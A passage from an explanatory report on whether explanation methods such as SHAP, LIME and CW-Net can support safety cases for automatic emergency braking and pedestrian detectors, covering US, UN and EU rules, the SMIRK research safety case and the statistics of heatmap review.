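Removing the object worked well for the cone, because the question was whether the cone mattered. The cyclist was the reason the car stopped, but removing him can't show which component braked, because without him both would have let the car drive on. The test that turns "Stop" into "Go" has the same limit when more than one component can brake.

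The log is the quickest check if the software records which module gave each order, but it shows only which module braked first. If the backup brakes at 15 m, the log looks the same whether the planner would have braked at 14 m or not responded to the cyclist at all. The replay can distinguish these cases, but it needs a simulator that can generate new sensor data, because the recorded images stop matching the car's position once the car no longer brakes where it did on the track. Without such a simulator, an engineer can still check whether the planner's last path before the backup took over ran through the cyclist.

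Even the speed recording gives some evidence of whether the car was following a plan to stop. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 32 m with gentle braking at 3 m/s² and 13.8 m in an emergency stop. A car that starts to slow down only 15 m from a cyclist it has had in view for several seconds was probably not following a plan to stop for him.

It matters which component braked because the backup is meant to brake when the planner fails to. Suppose a working planner fails to brake for one cyclist in 1,000, the backup fails for one in 100, and the failures are independent. A car with both fails to brake once in 100,000 encounters. A car whose planner ignores cyclists relies on the backup alone and fails once in 100. In twenty test runs on a track, both cars would most likely stop every time.

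### How far causal faithfulness goes

CW-Net's developers say it offers more than a post-hoc explanation. Eoin Kenny, the paper's lead author, told MIT News that it is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions", and Tomov writes that the final decision depends only on the concepts. If so, anything that changes the decision must first change a concept score. This guarantee is the strongest argument for CW-Net, and SHAP can't provide it for an ordinary network.

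However, the guarantee covers the scores, not the labels people read. One unit was labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" because its score matched that label in the training data, but on the test track it was active with no stopped vehicle present. Tomov describes this as the planner "hallucinating" a vehicle because of its training data. The score may equally have responded to something else on that stretch of track, such as a kerb or a shadow that often accompanied stopped vehicles in training. In either case, the score could have caused the stop. The explanation would then be causally faithful, but the label would still poorly describe what the unit had responded to.

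A concept score can also encode information that its label does not mention. Suppose the network learns to output 0.30 for "close to cyclist" on a dry road and 0.35 on a wet one, with no cyclist in sight, and the last part of the planner learns to brake earlier at 0.35. The decision would depend only on the concept scores, as designed, but a person reading the display could not tell that the road surface affected it. Training on a very large labelled dataset should make such side channels less likely but would not rule them out.

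Engineers can test for both problems. They can set one concept's score to zero in simulation and see whether the car still stops, which checks whether the score has the claimed effect. To check the label, they need scenes that show the concept without the things likely to appear with it, such as a stopped car on open tarmac, and scenes that show those things alone, such as an empty kerb. SHAP or LIME would also be useful here, because the concept score is a single number and can serve as the target score. The resulting heatmap might show which part of the scene made the planner respond to a vehicle that wasn't there, though all the earlier cautions about fill values and sampling would apply.

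Another limit is that adding CW-Net may change how the car drives. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving capability differed from that of leading planners by less than 1%, but an average over many scenes can hide a change in rare ones. If one scene in 1,000 calls for an emergency stop, a planner could fail every one and lose only 0.1% of its total score. A developer who adds CW-Net to a working planner would therefore have to repeat the emergency tests, which SHAP and LIME don't require.

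## What explanations can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A car maker could include SHAP or LIME heatmaps as evidence about its pedestrian detector. Whether it must do so depends on whether the rules for cars require explanations of individual outputs, or only good test performance or records of events such as crashes.

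### What the rules demand

FMVSS 127, the US safety standard for automatic emergency braking, sets performance requirements. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph. They must also avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. The tests include a pedestrian who crosses from behind an obstruction, a scenario that the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected. The tests measure only the car's behavior, so the quality of a heatmap doesn't affect whether the car passes.

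IIHS had asked for the darkness requirement after its research showed that existing systems performed poorly at night, as its president explains in Carrier Management (2024).

The deadline for large manufacturers is 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal is open for comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a new one, although the title of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that the systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency adds, in a passage quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, that manufacturers might be unable to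 certify their cars in time and so could not sell them. The industry has also sued to block the standard. The case is still pending, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report.

A separate US rule covers event data recorders, which store data about a vehicle around the time of a crash. NHTSA (2025) proposed phasing in the rule's latest version, from a quarter of each manufacturer's applicable vehicles in September 2028 to all of them in September 2031. These records can help establish when a car braked, but not why its detector gave a pedestrian a low score.

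UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires both tests and records. The car must log events such as the system's activation, its requests for the driver to take over, and its emergency manoeuvres.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves vehicles covered by EU type approval to vehicle legislation. Its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to these vehicles, but future rules made under vehicle legislation must take those requirements into account. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions covers areas such as credit and employment, not automatic braking.

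The technical standards are more open about what counts as evidence. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough, such as a detector that performs poorly at dusk. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) outlines the process from a draft of the standard. Engineers identify the risks, look for conditions that trigger them, test the known hazardous scenarios, and then search for unknown ones. UL 4600 takes a safety-case approach to autonomous products, according to *2.8 Explainability*, guidance by Omeiza and Kunze published by the University of York. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses AI in road vehicles, including the assurance argument for it.

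Borg and colleagues point out that standards such as ISO 21448 set high-level requirements and leave each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. A manufacturer may therefore offer heatmaps as evidence, but it has to show what they prove.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

SMIRK is a research system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues published the safety case for its machine-learning component along with the code. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a YOLOv5s detector checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects images that differ too much from the training images. The team deliberately kept the conditions easy, with a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h.

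The central claim is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The system can fail by missing a pedestrian or by "ghost braking" for something else. The team's limits are a miss rate of 7% for pedestrians within 50 m and one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 m.

The evidence consists of 34 items prescribed by AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning. They include requirements, datasets, a training log, test results, and arguments linking the results to the claims. None is a heatmap or any other explanation of a single output, so the case does not rely on attribution methods. Borg and colleagues write that their models "do not actively explain their outputs". The team did consider interpretability in one choice, measuring boxes with plain IoU instead of a more complex metric, partly so that an assessor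 could follow the argument.

Engineers who had not worked on the detector tested it on 208,884 images of three simulated people who were absent from the training data. Each percentage below is a share of the images in which that person appears.

| Images of | Misses, detector alone | Misses, with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| construction worker | 54 (0.08%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| woman in business clothes | 74 (0.11%) | 87 (0.13%) |
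| child | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| anyone touching the image edge | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

Most of the misses for the child occurred beyond 80 m, outside the range that the requirements cover.

Borg and colleagues conclude that the software meets every requirement, and its overall figures do. They report a miss rate of 3.2% within 50 m with the anomaly detector, well below the limit of 7%. The software needs the anomaly detector because without it, false positives within 80 m occur in 0.21% of images, above the limit of 0.1%. The anomaly detector cut that to 0.015%, but it also added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them (92%) were images of the construction worker. The Honda and Mazda in the IIHS tests also failed to slow for a dummy with reflective strips like a road worker's, although nothing shows that the two failures share a cause.

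A single rejection can matter a great deal because SMIRK ignores a rejected object in all later images. In 25 full simulations with a pedestrian, the system started braking every time, including all four with the construction worker. Those four runs are weak evidence, since a system that failed in half of such encounters would still brake in all four about 6% of the time. The car also hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 runs, but both count as passes because the test only checks whether braking starts.

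The last row of the table shows another weakness. The detector alone missed 165 people who touched the edge of the image, and its misses within 50 m also totalled 165, so almost every close-range miss was probably a person partly outside the frame. The miss rate for these people is more than twice the overall limit, but there are so few of them that it barely shows in the average. Borg and colleagues call this group "occluded", but it doesn't represent pedestrians half hidden by a parked van, a case that never occurs on SMIRK's empty road.

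Sorting the results into groups was enough to find both problems. To investigate the construction worker further, an engineer could explain the anomaly detector's score without SHAP or LIME. The detector's network compresses each image, reconstructs it, and averages the squared error over all the pixels. A map of these errors would require no fill value or sampling, and it would show exactly which pixels pushed the average over the limit.

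### Development, safety cases and monitoring

During development, a heatmap only has to suggest something worth testing. If it highlights kerbs that the detector doesn't use, the engineer loses an afternoon photographing people away from kerbs. She needs to know whether heatmaps help her find more real faults per hour of work than other methods, such as sorting the missed pedestrians into groups. In a fair trial, researchers would plant faults in several copies of a detector and give heatmaps to half of the engineers looking for them. The husky experiment came close to this, but it had no control group and the fault was easy to guess.

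A heatmap in a safety case has to do more, because an assessor may rely on it to accept a claim such as "this detector does not depend on kerbs". The manufacturer would need to show that:

- the method reveals a dependence on kerbs when engineers deliberately train one into the same type of detector;
- the heatmaps change little with a new random seed;
- they are as faithful on the roads where the car will drive as on the test images, which the comparison of PIE and JAAD leaves in doubt;
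- reviewers notice the fault when a heatmap shows it.

A manufacturer that used SHAP or LIME heatmaps in a safety case would have to check them again whenever it retrained the detector. Even then, the heatmaps would directly support only claims about pedestrians the detector had found.

Software could monitor the detector on the road by flagging detections whose heatmaps look unusual. Most heatmaps take too long to compute to influence braking, so the software would have to check recorded frames afterwards. It would be useful only if it caught errors that the detector's confidence doesn't already reveal. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, a heatmap measure added almost nothing to what confidence already revealed. False alarms are also a problem. At 10 frames per second, wrongly flagging 0.1% of frames would produce 36 false alarms per hour of driving.

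The SMIRK team tested the system's anomaly detector by counting the false positives it removed and the correct pedestrian detections it rejected. The detector isn't an explanation method, but these tests show the sort of evidence a monitor needs.

### What 300 convincing heatmaps prove

Suppose a manufacturer picks 300 detections at random and a reviewer finds nothing wrong in any of the heatmaps. If the detector relied on the wrong features in a share p of all its detections, and the review always exposed this, the chance of finding no such case among 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

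p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

The manufacturer could then say with 95% confidence that the detector relies on the wrong features in less than about 1% of its detections.

That conclusion assumes that the heatmap always shows a fault when there is one, and that the reviewer always notices it. If a heatmap shows the fault with probability q, and the reviewer notices a visible fault with probability r, the upper bound becomes roughly 0.99% / (q × r).

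| Heatmap shows the fault (q) | Reviewer notices it (r) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 80% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 50% | 9.9% |
| 0% | any value | no bound |

The last row describes the warm blob from the opening section. That blob would pass all 300 reviews no matter what the detector was using, so reviewing more blobs wouldn't help.

The manufacturer can estimate q and r by mixing in heatmaps from detectors with planted faults, without telling the reviewers. The estimates would apply only to faults like the planted ones. Nearly all the students in the husky experiment named the snow or background once they had seen the explanations, so r can be high for an obvious fault, but a kerb beside someone's shoes is much harder to notice.

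The sample matters too. Three hundred frames from one drive may show only a few different pedestrians, and the calculation assumes 300 independent cases.

Suppose the manufacturer instead runs the detector on 300 separate photographs of pedestrians who are partly hidden or in poor light. If it finds all of them, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of such pedestrians it misses. The calculation doesn't use q or r, but somebody still has to label the pedestrians correctly, and the photographs have to represent the conditions in question. If the detector misses 12, the estimated miss rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 7%, which an assessor can compare directly with a requirement.

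SMIRK's results show that a direct test can expose a serious weakness with only a few images. SMIRK missed 16% of people at the image edge. At that rate, a test on 20 independent images of people there would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.84²⁰) of including at least one miss. Three hundred heatmaps of successful detections might all look fine, because they would not include the people the system missed.

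A detector that takes 10 milliseconds per image can process 300 photographs in three seconds, whereas the heatmaps could take hours to compute and more hours to review. But the manufacturer can make heatmaps from recordings it already has, while it may have to stage and photograph hidden pedestrians for the direct test. The direct test also doesn't show why the detector succeeded. If all 300 people stand near kerbs, a detector that depends on kerbs could pass, and a heatmap might prompt someone to take photographs without kerbs.

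### Should the law require explanations?

Omeiza and Kunze argue for explanations mainly on grounds of accountability. Many companies contribute to an automated car's perception, planning and control, so it can be unclear who should answer for a crash. They argue that the car should be able to explain what it detected, planned and did in terms the person asking can understand. Passengers might want this during a journey, while developers, accident investigators and insurers need it for their work.

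They consider existing regulation too general and call for more concrete guidelines. They cite a recommendation from the UK's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to interrogate the decision-making system after an incident. The laboratory also recommended making automated decisions explainable and storing key data from before, during and after an accident. These recommendations were advice to a consultation and imposed no legal duty.

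Accountability is a good reason to want explanations, because a bereaved family can't learn from a test passed before sale why a particular car failed to brake. But if a law required only "an explanation", a manufacturer could satisfy it with a heatmap that doesn't reflect how the system made its decision. The law would need to specify how manufacturers must test faithfulness. Omeiza and Kunze list several methods, including planting a known feature in the training data and altering the input to see how the system responds. They also report that research on autonomous driving has mostly relied on user studies instead, which assess qualities such as plausibility and trust.

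One of their studies compared four kinds of explanation. Positive comments about trust increased only among participants who were told why the car had not acted differently. This result could help a designer choose how to word explanations, but greater trust is an improvement only if the car is trustworthy.

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues against relying on post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, she argues, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. She also objects that a saliency map shows which part of an image mattered but not what the network did with it, and that maps for a correct and an incorrect label can look almost the same. She recommends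 building models that people can understand directly. She disputes that these must be less accurate, and for images she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes.

Feifel tested that alternative in pedestrian detectors, with mixed results. The prototypes were hard to interpret, and the named body parts didn't determine where the network drew its boxes. A manufacturer that followed Rudin's advice today would therefore still have to test whether the readable part of its detector was responsible for the detection.

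Jacovi and Goldberg's standard is less strict than Rudin's, since they ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular purpose. An engineer looking for faults can tolerate explanations that are wrong one time in ten, because she checks each lead before acting on it. An assessor who accepts a claim because of a heatmap may never find out that the claim was wrong. Rudin's objection to heatmaps is therefore much stronger in a safety case than in a laboratory.

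The National Physical Laboratory's advice to store key data would be useful whichever side is right about post-hoc explanations. If a manufacturer keeps the camera frames, the detector's scores, the braking orders and the exact version of the software, investigators can later apply any explanation method. They can also check the result by altering the frames and running the same detector again.
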